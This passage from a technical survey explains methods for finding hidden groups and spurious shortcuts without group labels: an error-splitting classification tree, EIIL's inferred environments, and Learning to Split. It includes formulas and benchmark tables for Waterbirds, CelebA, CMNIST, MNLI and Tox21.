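*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also argues that separate heads have a theoretical advantage over a single classifier. In its example, each image has a background feature with mean ±2 and a bird feature with mean ±1, both with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best single linear classifier ignores the background and has a worst-group error of 15.9%. Two specialists, one for matching backgrounds and one for mismatched ones, would each have an error of 1.3%. However, they use the background in opposite ways, and a new image has no label showing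 which specialist to use. When all four groups are equally common, the background carries no information about the bird, so no classifier can have an average error below 15.9%. The tree cannot achieve the 1.3% error in this example, because its worst-group error is at least as high as its average error.

### When to stop splitting

More rounds can split the data into fragments, so the method needs a stopping rule that works without group labels. The method groups validation images by the leaf the tree predicts for them, tracing leaves from the third round back to their parents in the second. With two classes, this always gives four groups. The lowest accuracy among them is the pseudo worst-group accuracy. Since each leaf belongs to one class, a group's accuracy is the share of its images that are actually in that class.

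A deeper tree is acceptable if its score is no more than

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}}$$

below the best score so far, *p*\*, where *n* is the number of images in the worst group. If the best score is 82% and the worst group has 100 images, the tolerance is 7.5 points. When a score falls further than that, the method stops and returns the round with the highest score. The same score guides the choice of hyperparameters, with 50 to 100 trials per dataset.

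The pseudo score ranks models better than it estimates their accuracy. Its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy during training was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on CMNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on ISIC and 0.43 on U-MNIST. On CelebA it averaged 70% after the second round, when true worst-group test accuracy was 86.1%. GEORGE's worst-cluster accuracy had instead overestimated true worst-group accuracy.

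The first split accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 18.6% after the first round to 87.8% after the second, then fell to 86.8% after the third. On CelebA the third round lowered it from 86.1% to 82.0%, and the stopping rule selected two rounds in four of five runs.

### Comparison on five benchmarks

The paper compares the tree with eight other methods. Correct-n-Contrast trains a second network to give similar features to images that share a class but seem to differ in the shortcut. EIIL infers environments from a reference model, and deep feature reweighting retrains on validation data. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) cluster maps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction and use the clusters in place of group labels.

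The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where it gives AUROC on biopsied lesions. An asterisk marks a number copied from an earlier paper.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | CMNIST, five classes | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7%* | 89.3%* | 96.8%* | 78.5%* | 0.875* |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7%* | 81.1%* | 92.2% | 74.5%* | 0.827 |
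| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation | 88.5%* | 88.8%* | 92.8% | 77.4%* | 0.870 |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3%* | 81.3%* | 94.0% | 72.8%* | 0.877 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 92.1%* | 86.9%* | 97.1% | – | 0.876 |
| ERM | None | 63.3%* | 40.3%* | 93.9%* | 0.0%* | 0.875* |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2%* | 53.7%* | 95.7%* | 76.4%* | 0.876* |
| ExMap | None | 92.5%* | 84.4%* | 96.7% | – | 0.878 |
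| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 0.880 |

The tree's best result is on CelebA, where it beats every other method that uses no group labels. On Waterbirds it trails ExMap by 4.5 points. It does worse than GEORGE on U-MNIST and CMNIST, and slightly worse than plain ERM on U-MNIST. It leads on ISIC, but only by 0.005 over ERM.

Small differences are hard to interpret because, on Waterbirds, CelebA and CMNIST, every number except the tree's is copied from another paper, with its own tuning. The GEORGE row also depends on how GEORGE uses its groups, not just how it finds them. When Chakraborty and colleagues combined GEORGE's clustering with last-layer retraining instead of group DRO, the combination reached 91.7% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

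The tree also benefits from balanced validation data, on both CMNIST and Waterbirds. Its results on CMNIST can vary widely between runs. The standard deviation was 2.8 points over five runs in the main experiment, but a separate three-run test of the default settings averaged only 54.5% after the second round, with a standard deviation of 30.9 points.

### What the hard branches catch

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also includes a table of how much of each group ends up in each leaf of the two-round tree. The table pairs each minority group with the rest of its class.

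| Dataset | Minority group | Caught in the hard leaf | Rest of the class | Kept in the easy leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 82.2% | Landbirds on land | 92.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 74.4% | Waterbirds on water | 89.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 73.3% | Blond women | 74.2% |
| CelebA | Women who are not blond | 28.7% | Men who are not blond | 85.1% |
| U-MNIST | Eights | 71.4% | Other digits from 5 to 9 | 86.4% |
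| CMNIST | Digits with mismatched colours | 83.7% | Digits with matching colours | 98.7% |
| ISIC | Benign lesions without a patch | 47.3% | Benign lesions with a patch | 99.7% |

On ISIC, more than half of the patch-free benign lesions fall outside the hard leaf. This group is the largest, with 9,861 of the 19,124 training images, so the network has many examples to learn from. The split follows difficulty, so a patch-free lesion that is easy to classify need not end up in the hard leaf. The same explanation fits non-blond women, whom ERM already classifies well.

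A hard leaf can have a high capture rate and still contain mostly other examples. If the U-MNIST rates applied to the training set, the hard leaf would catch 167 of the 234 eights. But 13.6% of the 18,859 other digits in the class would also fall outside the easy leaf, and if they all went to the hard one, it would contain about 2,560 of them. A user who looked for a pattern in that leaf might not notice the eights.

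### Errors with other causes

The main objection to splitting by errors is that a network can misclassify examples for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. It may not have trained long enough, as with the waterbirds on water in the Just Train Twice error set, or the examples may be hard. On ISIC, where even true group labels did not help, upweighting the errors with Just Train Twice gave an overall AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.957 for ERM.

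Wrong labels are the third cause. Suppose a network follows the shortcut perfectly, but a share η of the labels is wrong at random. The errors are then the majority examples with wrong labels and the minority examples with right ones. So η takes the place of ε in the formula above, and with 10% wrong labels, correctly labelled minority examples make up only 32% of the errors. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that Just Train Twice mainly upweighted mislabelled images when there was label noise. A loss function designed to resist wrong labels does not solve the problem. As *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out, a network trained with such a loss correctly disagrees with the wrong labels, which puts the mislabelled examples in the error set.

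## EIIL: inferring the partition that most violates invariance

Splitting by errors assumes that a model errs mainly on examples where the shortcut fails. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel instead start from the principle that a reliable feature should have the same relation to the label throughout the data. Their method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), searches for the two-way split of the training data on which a reference model most severely violates this invariance, then trains a new model to satisfy it across that split.

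### Environments and the invariance condition

The rule comes from research on data collected under several conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in photographs from another, 90% do. Each country is an environment, a part of the data in which the shortcut is linked to the label with a particular strength. The link between pasture and cows changes between environments, but a cow's shape identifies it in both.

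Let Φ(*x*) be a model's representation of an input *x*. The invariance condition requires that for every value *h* of the representation and every pair of environments,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2]$$

If the labels are 0 and 1, the expected label is the share of examples labelled 1. Among images that the model represents identically, this share must be the same in every environment.

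CMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, has two training environments of 25,000 images each. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A model that represents only colour therefore violates the invariance condition. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in both training environments and the test set, so a model that represents only shape satisfies it.

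Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, trains a model to be accurate and to satisfy this condition at the same time. In its practical form, Φ(*x*) is the model's output score, and IRM minimizes

$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where *R<sup>e</sup>* is the average loss in environment *e*. The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. To compute it, imagine multiplying all the model's scores by a number *w*. A larger *w* makes the model more confident and a smaller one makes it less confident. If neither change would lower the loss in an environment, the derivative there is zero.

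A classifier that uses only colour and gives its predicted label a probability of 85% is too confident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, and not confident enough in the one where colour is right 90% of the time. The derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087, and no single level of confidence makes both zero. A shape classifier with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

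The penalty only works if the environments differ. In simulations, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that more data could not make up for a lack of variation between environments. With 2,000 examples, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 54% when the environments did not vary and 76% when they varied strongly, and IRM gained more than ERM from the variation.

### The three steps

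IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the model to shrink the penalty. EIIL first does the reverse:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example *i* a probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of belonging to the first environment, and 1 − *q<sub>i</sub>* of belonging to the second. Start from random values and adjust them to make the reference model's penalty as large as possible. Then draw each example's environment from its final probability.
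3. Train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, with IRM or another method that needs environments, such as group DRO.

If Φ̃ is the reference model and *q<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) the probability that example *i* belongs to environment *e*, step 2 solves

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{e} \left| \frac{d}{dw} \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \Big|_{w=1} \right|$$

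The search adjusts only one number per training example, so it takes little compute on large networks. Creager and colleagues report that EIIL took 0.4% longer on Waterbirds than group DRO alone.

### The worst possible split

If the reference model represents only the shortcut, splitting the examples into two environments by whether their label agrees with the shortcut violates the invariance condition as much as any split can (Proposition 1 of the EIIL paper).

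CMNIST shows why. In the pooled training data, 85% of red images have label 1 and 85% of green images have label 0. The table shows the share of images labelled 1 in each environment under three splits. The last column is the difference between the environments, averaged over the two colours.

| Split | Red images labelled 1 | Green images labelled 1 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random halves | 85% and 85% | 15% and 15% | 0 |
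| The handmade environments | 80% and 90% | 20% and 10% | 0.1 |
| Label agrees or disagrees with colour | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 1 |

Two shares cannot differ by more than 1, so the last split is the worst possible. It affects IRM even more than you would expect from the last column, since the IRM penalty for the colour classifier with 85% confidence is about 150 times larger than with the handmade environments.

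The split is useful only if the intended feature stays invariant across it. On CMNIST it does, because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped labels and colours independently, so shape matches the label in 75% of the images in both inferred environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance a learner needs.

### When the search amounts to splitting by errors

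With two classes, step 2 has a simple solution. Let *z* be the reference model's score, which is positive when the model predicts class 1, and let σ(*z*) be the probability it gives to that class. The contribution of one example to the derivative is

$$(\sigma(z) - y)\, z$$

This is negative for every correctly classified example, because more confidence would lower its loss, and positive for every misclassified one. Contributions with opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment has all the correctly classified examples and the other has all the errors.

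So if the search reaches its optimum, EIIL splits the data exactly as Just Train Twice would with the same reference model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) illustrates EIIL with the same split, between examples the model confidently gets right and examples it gets wrong. EIIL then trains with an invariance penalty or group DRO, instead of repeating the misclassified examples as Just Train Twice does.

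Creager and colleagues also give a faster version that bins examples by the reference model's score, then puts the two classes within each bin into different environments. Each bin then has the maximum violation of 1, whichever environment gets the examples labelled 1, so many splits tie for the largest violation. One of these splits puts the examples whose labels match the model's prediction into the first environment in every bin, which again separates correct answers from errors.

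On CMNIST the reference model was so confident that only two bins contained any images, and the binned version did split the images by the model's errors. Its test accuracy was 69.0%, almost the same as the gradient search's 68.4%.

### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on CMNIST, Waterbirds, CivilComments and Adult-Confounded. Adult-Confounded is a version of a 1994 US census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the census data so that 94% of men and 6% of women have the positive label in the training set, and reversed these rates in the test set.

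The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CivilComments, and overall test accuracy for the other two datasets, where the correlation reverses at test time. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a method that used the true environments or groups.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | True labels | How the settings were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) | Published IRM settings, no further tuning |
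| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) | Published group DRO settings, originally chosen with group labels |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1% | 78.8% | – | Test accuracy, best of 20 random settings |

On CMNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the handmade environments, as the stronger violation in the inferred split would suggest. A classifier trained on greyscale images, which show only shape, reached 72.6%. GEORGE scored only 12.8%. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because it looks for clusters within a single class, whereas a useful environment on CMNIST contains both. *Learning from Failure* reached 90.0% with its default setting, but its training accuracy was 15.0%, so it had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested instead of learning shape.

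On Waterbirds, the reference model trained for only one epoch, and the new model trained with group DRO. Most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water ended up in the same inferred environment. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Reference models that trained for longer gave worse results, probably because a network relies most on the background early in training. The right stopping point is hard to find without group labels, and EIIL's scores on this dataset in other papers range from 69.2% to 87.3%.

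On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used the error-splitting version of EIIL and tuned the reference model, along with everything else, by worst-group validation accuracy. This selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its errors are all the comments of the other class, so EIIL was equivalent to group DRO with the two class labels as groups. The 5.4-point gain over ERM came from prioritizing the class on which the model did worse, and had little to do with discovering groups, since the split used no information about which comments mention which identities.

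The results on Adult-Confounded show most clearly which parts of the method matter. In a separate set of runs, EIIL with IRM reached 79.8% accuracy. Without the invariance penalty it still reached 69.2%, because the loss weights the two environments equally whatever their size, so each example in the smaller one counts more. IRM with random environments reached only 17.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding the split and reweighting the data, and the penalty added 10.6 points. But Creager and colleagues chose the settings by test accuracy, and they acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic for every method they compared.

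### When the reference model has learned the right feature

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the fraction of CMNIST labels they flipped. Colour agreed with the label in 85% of the pooled training images at every noise level. Shape agreed in 75% at the standard noise level of 25%, but in 95% when they flipped only 5% of the labels. Below 15% noise, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM can get lower training error by relying on shape.

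The results followed this change:

- Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the handmade environments.
- Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM.
- Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

The failure comes from how EIIL builds its environments. If the reference model uses shape, its errors are the images with flipped labels. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in the two environments, assuming the reference model uses only one feature.

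| Label noise | Reference model uses | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Colour | 75% and 75% | 100% and 0% | Shape |
| 5% | Shape | 100% and 0% | 85% and 85% | Colour |

In the second row, shape appears unstable and colour appears reliable. Invariant training then discards shape and keeps colour, which predicts the label correctly for only 10% of the test images, so EIIL turns a good model into a bad one. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference with a hand-coded classifier that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

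EIIL therefore treats whatever the reference model relies on as the shortcut. It does not check whether this is correct, and MCOLOR, a counterpart to CMNIST in which colour is the feature to keep, exposes this weakness. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, writes that EIIL "does not provide any free lunch". It replaces human environment labels with the assumption that the reference model will fail under the shifts that matter.

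Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between the training data and a validation set with a shift like the one expected in use. This avoids labelling individual examples, but someone must still know what kind of shift to expect and collect data that contain it.

### Two shortcuts at once

A reference model can also rely on several shortcuts. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that a split into majority and minority examples can then expose only the strongest shortcut.

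Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of 1,000 images and a small patch agrees in 80%, independently of colour within each class. A model that uses both does best to follow colour when the two conflict, so it misclassifies the 100 images in which colour is misleading. The patch agrees with the label in 80 of these 100 images and in 720 of the other 900, which is 80% in both environments. The patch therefore passes the invariance test, and the new model can keep using it.

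Chen and colleagues built a digit dataset with these two kinds of shortcut, on which a model that used only shape would score about 75%. When they selected models on validation data with the same correlations as the training data, EIIL scored between 50.6% and 51.4%, depending on the invariance penalty, and ERM scored 50.6%. Even the true majority/minority split gave 50.7%. Selecting on data from the test distribution raised EIIL to between 63.6% and 65.1%. Much of its apparent success therefore depended on information a user would not have.

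They also identify a problem with class proportions. If one environment contains mostly one class, the expected label can differ between environments even for a model that ignores every shortcut. The invariance condition then penalizes the model that training is supposed to find. A perfect split of Waterbirds avoids this problem, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.3 to 1 whether or not the background matches. But in the Just Train Twice error set, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by more than two to one. On MNLI, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one EIIL environment and 0.17 in the second.

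Their alternative uses more than two groups. It repeatedly divides the data by the reference model's score until the score no longer helps to predict the label within a group, then reweights each group to have the same class proportions. On the digit dataset, this method scored between 59.8% and 62.5% without using test data for model selection. When trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is no longer a reliable sign of entailment, it scored between 68.6% and 69.7%, compared with 64.9% for ERM and at most 65.6% for EIIL. Reweighting EIIL's two environments to balance the classes did not help, which suggests that the split was the larger problem.

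One can also run EIIL again after it has dealt with the first shortcut. Creager found an early version of this unstable, but he describes later work by Mishra and Liu that made repeated inference work in practice.

Creager and colleagues also tried updating the environments as the new model learned, alternating between the two, but saw no benefit. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the split from an early stage of the model being trained instead of from a separate reference model. In a matched comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. But after the last layer was refitted on validation data with group labels, the early-stage version reached 90.3% and the version with a separate reference model reached 90.6%.

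## Learning to Split: training a splitter to find splits that defeat generalization

EIIL builds its environments from the mistakes of one frozen reference model, while Learning to Split (Bao and Barzilay) trains a new model for every candidate split. Learning to Split searches for a way to divide the data so that a classifier trained on the training split fails on the testing split. Such a failure suggests that the training split misrepresents the examples in the testing split, as photographs of waterbirds only on water would misrepresent waterbirds on land.

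A classifier too weak for the task does badly everywhere, so its accuracy hardly differs between two random parts of a dataset. A large accuracy gap between the splits requires a real difference between their examples.

### The Splitter and the Predictor

The Splitter takes an example's input *x<sub>i</sub>* and label *y<sub>i</sub>* and outputs the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the example belongs in the training split. The Predictor is an ordinary classifier that sees only the input. The algorithm alternates between them:

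1. Start with a Splitter that assigns examples at random.
2. Use the Splitter to divide the whole dataset into a training split and a testing split.
3. Initialize a new Predictor and train it by ERM on two thirds of the training split. Use the remaining third to decide when to stop.
4. Test the Predictor on the testing split and compute the gap in accuracy between the splits.
5. Update the Splitter, one small batch at a time, until its loss stops falling.
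6. Go back to step 2 with the updated Splitter, and stop when the gap no longer grows.

Step 5 is the inner loop, and steps 2 to 6 form the outer loop. The Predictor has to be trained from scratch on each pass of the outer loop. Otherwise it would already have been trained on some of the examples now in the testing split, and the gap would look too small.

No one has labelled which examples belong in which split, so the Splitter needs some other target. Bao and Barzilay use the Predictor's correctness. Moving a correctly classified example out of the testing split lowers the accuracy on what remains, so its target is the training split. A misclassified example should stay where it is. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the Predictor is right about example *i* and 0 when it is wrong, the gap loss is

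$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{gap}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}} \big[ c_i \ln p_i + (1 - c_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \big]$$

This is the usual loss for a two-class classifier, where the label is whether the prediction was correct. The sum includes only the testing split because a network can get its training examples right just by memorizing them.

Bao and Barzilay could have trained the Splitter more directly in two ways. The first is to backpropagate the Predictor's test loss through its whole training run, which shows how each assignment affected the loss. This requires higher-order gradients, which take a lot of computation. Training the Predictor on small samples would reduce the computation, but the sample size would then bias the Splitter's decisions. The second is reinforcement learning, which avoids these gradients by treating the gap and the constraints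 as a reward. But each split then gets only a single number as its reward, and on Waterbirds the Splitter would have to learn how to make 5,994 assignments from that number. In preliminary experiments, Bao and Barzilay found this signal too sparse for the Splitter to learn meaningful splits.

Although correctness is a good guide, a new testing split made up only of the Predictor's mistakes on the current one might be far too small or contain mostly one class. It would also miss every counterexample (an example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label) that started in the training split. The Splitter can find these because it is a trained network and tends to give similar examples similar probabilities. After learning from a few waterbirds on land in the testing split, it can move the others there too.

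On Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, the Splitter is an image or text encoder followed by a single linear layer that takes the encoder's features and the label as input. Because the layer is linear, the label only adds a fixed amount to the score of every example in its class and can't change how the background affects the score. So to group waterbirds on land with landbirds on water, and separate them from the other birds, the encoder has to learn to tell from the image whether the bird and background match.

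The search usually converges within 50 rounds of the outer loop. Each round trains a Predictor from scratch, so the method can take as much compute as dozens of ordinary training runs, plus the compute for updating the Splitter.

### Constraints against trivial splits

A classifier can fail on a testing split for uninteresting reasons. If the training split has only a handful of images, the Predictor has too little to learn from. If it has only polar bears and the testing split only samoyeds (white, fluffy dogs), the Predictor will call every samoyed a polar bear. Neither split says anything about a shortcut, so Bao and Barzilay add a penalty for each:

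$$\Omega_1 = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z) \,\|\, \text{Bernoulli}(\delta)\big)$$

$$\Omega_2 = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid z = 1) \,\|\, P(y)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid z = 0) \,\|\, P(y)\big)$$

Here *z* is 1 for examples in the training split and 0 for those in the testing split. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Ω<sub>1</sub> penalizes splits in which the share of training examples differs from the target δ, which is 0.75 in all the experiments. Ω<sub>2</sub> penalizes splits whose class proportions differ from those of the whole dataset.

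Both penalties use the Splitter's probabilities directly. The training share is the average of all the *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the share of a class within the training split is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* over that class divided by the sum over all examples. The full loss is the plain sum

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{gap}} + \Omega_1 + \Omega_2$$

Each update computes the penalties on a batch from the whole dataset and the gap loss on a batch from the testing split. As correctly classified examples leave the testing split, Ω<sub>1</sub> pushes the Splitter to replace them, preferably with examples that resemble the Predictor's mistakes.

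### Polar bears and samoyeds

Bao and Barzilay illustrate the idea with polar bears and samoyeds. Suppose a dataset has 40 polar bears on snow, 10 polar bears on grass, 40 samoyeds on grass and 10 samoyeds on snow. If the Predictor learns only the background, it labels every animal on snow "polar bear" and every animal on grass "samoyed".

With a random 80/20 split, the testing split contains, on average, 8 polar bears on snow, 2 polar bears on grass, 8 samoyeds on grass and 2 samoyeds on snow. The Predictor gets 16 of these 20 images right, an accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy on the training split is also 80%, so there is no gap between the splits to suggest a problem.

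The Splitter then learns from those 20 images. If it gives every image a 0.8 probability of being in the training split, its gap loss is 0.50. If it gives the 16 correctly classified images 0.99 and the 4 misclassified ones 0.01, the loss falls to 0.01. If the Splitter has learned to recognize mismatched animals and backgrounds in general, it will assign all 20 mismatched images in the dataset to the testing split, including the 16 that the Predictor trained on in the first round. A new Predictor trained on the 80 matching images can classify them all correctly by using the background, but it then gets every testing image wrong.

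The size penalty for this split is

$$\Omega_1 = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.75} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.25} \approx 0.052 - 0.045 = 0.007$$

Each class makes up half of the dataset, half of the training split and half of the testing split, so Ω<sub>2</sub> is zero. The random split has the same penalties. The table also includes the two kinds of trivial split for comparison.

| Split | Training images | Testing images | Test accuracy | Ω<sub>1</sub> | Ω<sub>2</sub> |
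|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80, mixed | 20, mixed | 80% | 0.007 | 0 |
| Learned | 80, animal matches background | 20, animal does not match | 0% | 0.007 | 0 |
| Tiny training split | 2 of each animal | 48 of each animal | Near chance | 1.17 | 0 |
| One animal in each split | 50 polar bears | 50 samoyeds | 0% | 0.14 | 1.39 |

The last split defeats the Predictor just as completely as the learned one, but its penalties add about 1.5 to the loss.

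### The source of the 75% training share

Bao and Barzilay justify δ = 0.75 by claiming that minority groups typically make up 25% of the population. They cite *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention, not how large minority groups usually are. The study recruited 194 people into 10 online groups, where randomly matched pairs earned money by giving the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one. The confederates changed the convention in every group where they made up at least 25%, but in none where they made up less. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to be universal, even for social conventions.

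The number is therefore just a default, though probably harmless on Waterbirds. Bao and Barzilay ran the Splitter on the training and validation images together. About half of the 1,199 validation images have a mismatched background, so the combined set has roughly 840 mismatched images, or 14%. If the Splitter put exactly those into the testing split, Ω<sub>1</sub> would be only 0.04. If the testing split held 5% of the images, which is the mismatched share in the training data alone, Ω<sub>1</sub> would be 0.14. The penalty is soft enough that the Splitter can make the testing split smaller if that lowers the gap loss enough.

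Including the balanced validation images also helped by giving the Splitter about three and a half times as many counterexamples as the training set has.

### What the learned splits contained

Bao and Barzilay tested the method on six tasks: Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI, two on beer reviews (one on whether the reviewer liked the beer's look, the other on its aroma), and one on the toxicity of chemical compounds. The learned splits were much harder than random ones on all six, while the class proportions stayed similar across the two splits.

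On MNLI, a standard BERT classifier scored 79.4% on the testing split when the data was divided randomly. With the learned division, it scored 93.6% on the training split and 27.8% on the testing split. That is worse than guessing, which would score about a third because the three classes are similar in size, so the classifier had learned something that was misleading on the testing split.

Negation explains part of the drop in accuracy, but not most of it. In the training split, most sentence pairs with a negation word were contradictions, while in the testing split most were entailments or neutral pairs. However, only about 3,500 of the 206,175 pairs have a negation word without being contradictions. If the testing split held a quarter of the data, the classifier got about 37,000 pairs wrong, so pairs with a misleading negation word account for less than a tenth of the errors. Word overlap,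 which often goes with entailment in this dataset, is a likely cause of other errors, and some of the pairs may be hard or mislabelled. So a split can match a known shortcut even when that shortcut isn't the main reason for the failure.

On Waterbirds, the Splitter strengthened the link between landbirds and land backgrounds in the training split and weakened it in the testing split, as expected if it had found the intended shortcut.

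Tox21 is a better test of discovery because no one built a shortcut into it. The dataset has 12,707 chemical compounds, and the task was to predict whether each is active in a test of the androgen receptor (AR). Bao and Barzilay withheld the dataset's results for other toxicity tests from the algorithm. The testing split received 42% of all AR-active compounds, but 83% of those that were also active in a stress-response test called ATAD5. The split followed activity in another test, AhR, in a similar way, so the Splitter had picked up a chemical distinction that is not in the AR labels.

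The penalties do not guarantee that the Splitter meets its targets. It put 42% of the AR-active compounds in the testing split. If it had met both targets, with 25% of all compounds in the testing split and the same class proportions in both splits, only 25% of the AR-active compounds would have gone there.

Bao and Barzilay could interpret these splits because each dataset had extra labels to compare them with. Someone with only the compounds and their AR outcomes would have found that a model fails on certain AR-active compounds, but would still have needed to work out what those compounds have in common.

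### Wrong labels in the testing split

Like an error set, a learned split can collect mislabelled examples. If five of the polar bears on snow were labelled "samoyed", the Predictor that uses only the background would misclassify them, just as it misclassifies the real samoyeds on snow.

To measure this, Bao and Barzilay used the 60,000 training images of MNIST and replaced a share η of the labels, each with a different digit chosen at random. They kept δ at 0.75 because a user would not know how many labels were wrong. The table shows the best result any method could achieve with a testing split of exactly 15,000 images. Precision is the share of the testing split that has wrong labels, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that end up in the testing split.

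| Noise η | Wrong labels | Best possible precision | Best possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 12,000 | 80% | 100% |
| 70% | 42,000 | 100% | 36% |
| 80% | 48,000 | 100% | 31% |

The actual size of the testing split varied with the noise, so Bao and Barzilay computed the best possible result for each size. The Splitter came close to it at every noise level. At 10% and 20% noise, the testing split contained more than 99% of the mislabelled images, and correctly labelled images filled the rest. At 70% and 80%, more than 99% of the images in the testing split were mislabelled, but the split was too small to hold all the mislabelled images.

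The Predictor can still learn the digits when 80% of the labels are wrong, because the true digit remains the most common label for each kind of image. It appears 20% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appears about 9% of the time.

This is useful for cleaning data, since at 10% label noise annotators could find nearly all the errors by checking only the testing split, about a quarter of the images. But if the user mistakes the noise for a shortcut and applies robust training to the two splits, the training will put more weight on the wrong labels. Bao and Barzilay warn that this forces the model to memorize them. The drop in accuracy looks the same whether the splitter has found a shortcut or label noise, so the user has to inspect the examples to tell which it is.

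The MNIST result may not carry over fully to the other datasets. The MNIST Splitter has two hidden layers after the label comes in, so it can detect whether the digit and label agree. The Waterbirds Splitter has only one linear layer after that point, so unless it memorizes individual images, it can pick out waterbirds labelled as landbirds or landbirds labelled as waterbirds, but not both.

### Shortcuts without counterexamples

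Without the 20 mismatched images in the polar bear example, every polar bear would stand on snow and every samoyed on grass. A Predictor that uses only the background would then be right on every image in any testing split. The gap would be zero however the Splitter divided the data, so the method could not detect the shortcut. Bao and Barzilay state this limit and describe their method as a tool for understanding possible biases, not a guarantee of fairness.

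This limitation comes more from the data than from the algorithm. Nothing in those 80 images distinguishes "polar bear" from "snow", so dividing them differently would not help. Separating the two would require collecting new images, such as one of a polar bear on grass.

The method also returns only one split, which is a problem when a dataset has several shortcuts. Counterexamples to one shortcut may end up in both the training and testing splits, or the testing split may mix counterexamples to several shortcuts. Bao and Barzilay leave finding several different splits to future work.

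### Bias-amplified splits

A learned Splitter is not the only way to make a hard split. A fixed rule can choose the testing examples once, without repeatedly training new models to see whether they fail. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose such splits as tests for language models. They argue that filtering shortcuts out of the training data only hides the subtler ones. Their splits do the opposite, with a training set that contains only "biased" examples, on which simple cues work, and a test set that contains only "anti-biased" ones, on which they fail. The name covers three different rules for marking an example as anti-biased:

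- **Training dynamics.** Train a model on the task and average the probability it gives the correct label over all epochs. The examples with the lowest averages are anti-biased.
- **Partial input.** Do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as the second sentence of each MNLI pair. Such a model cannot do the real task, so it has to rely on cues.
- **Minority labels.** Cluster the examples by a trained model's features. In each cluster, the most common label is biased and every other label is anti-biased.

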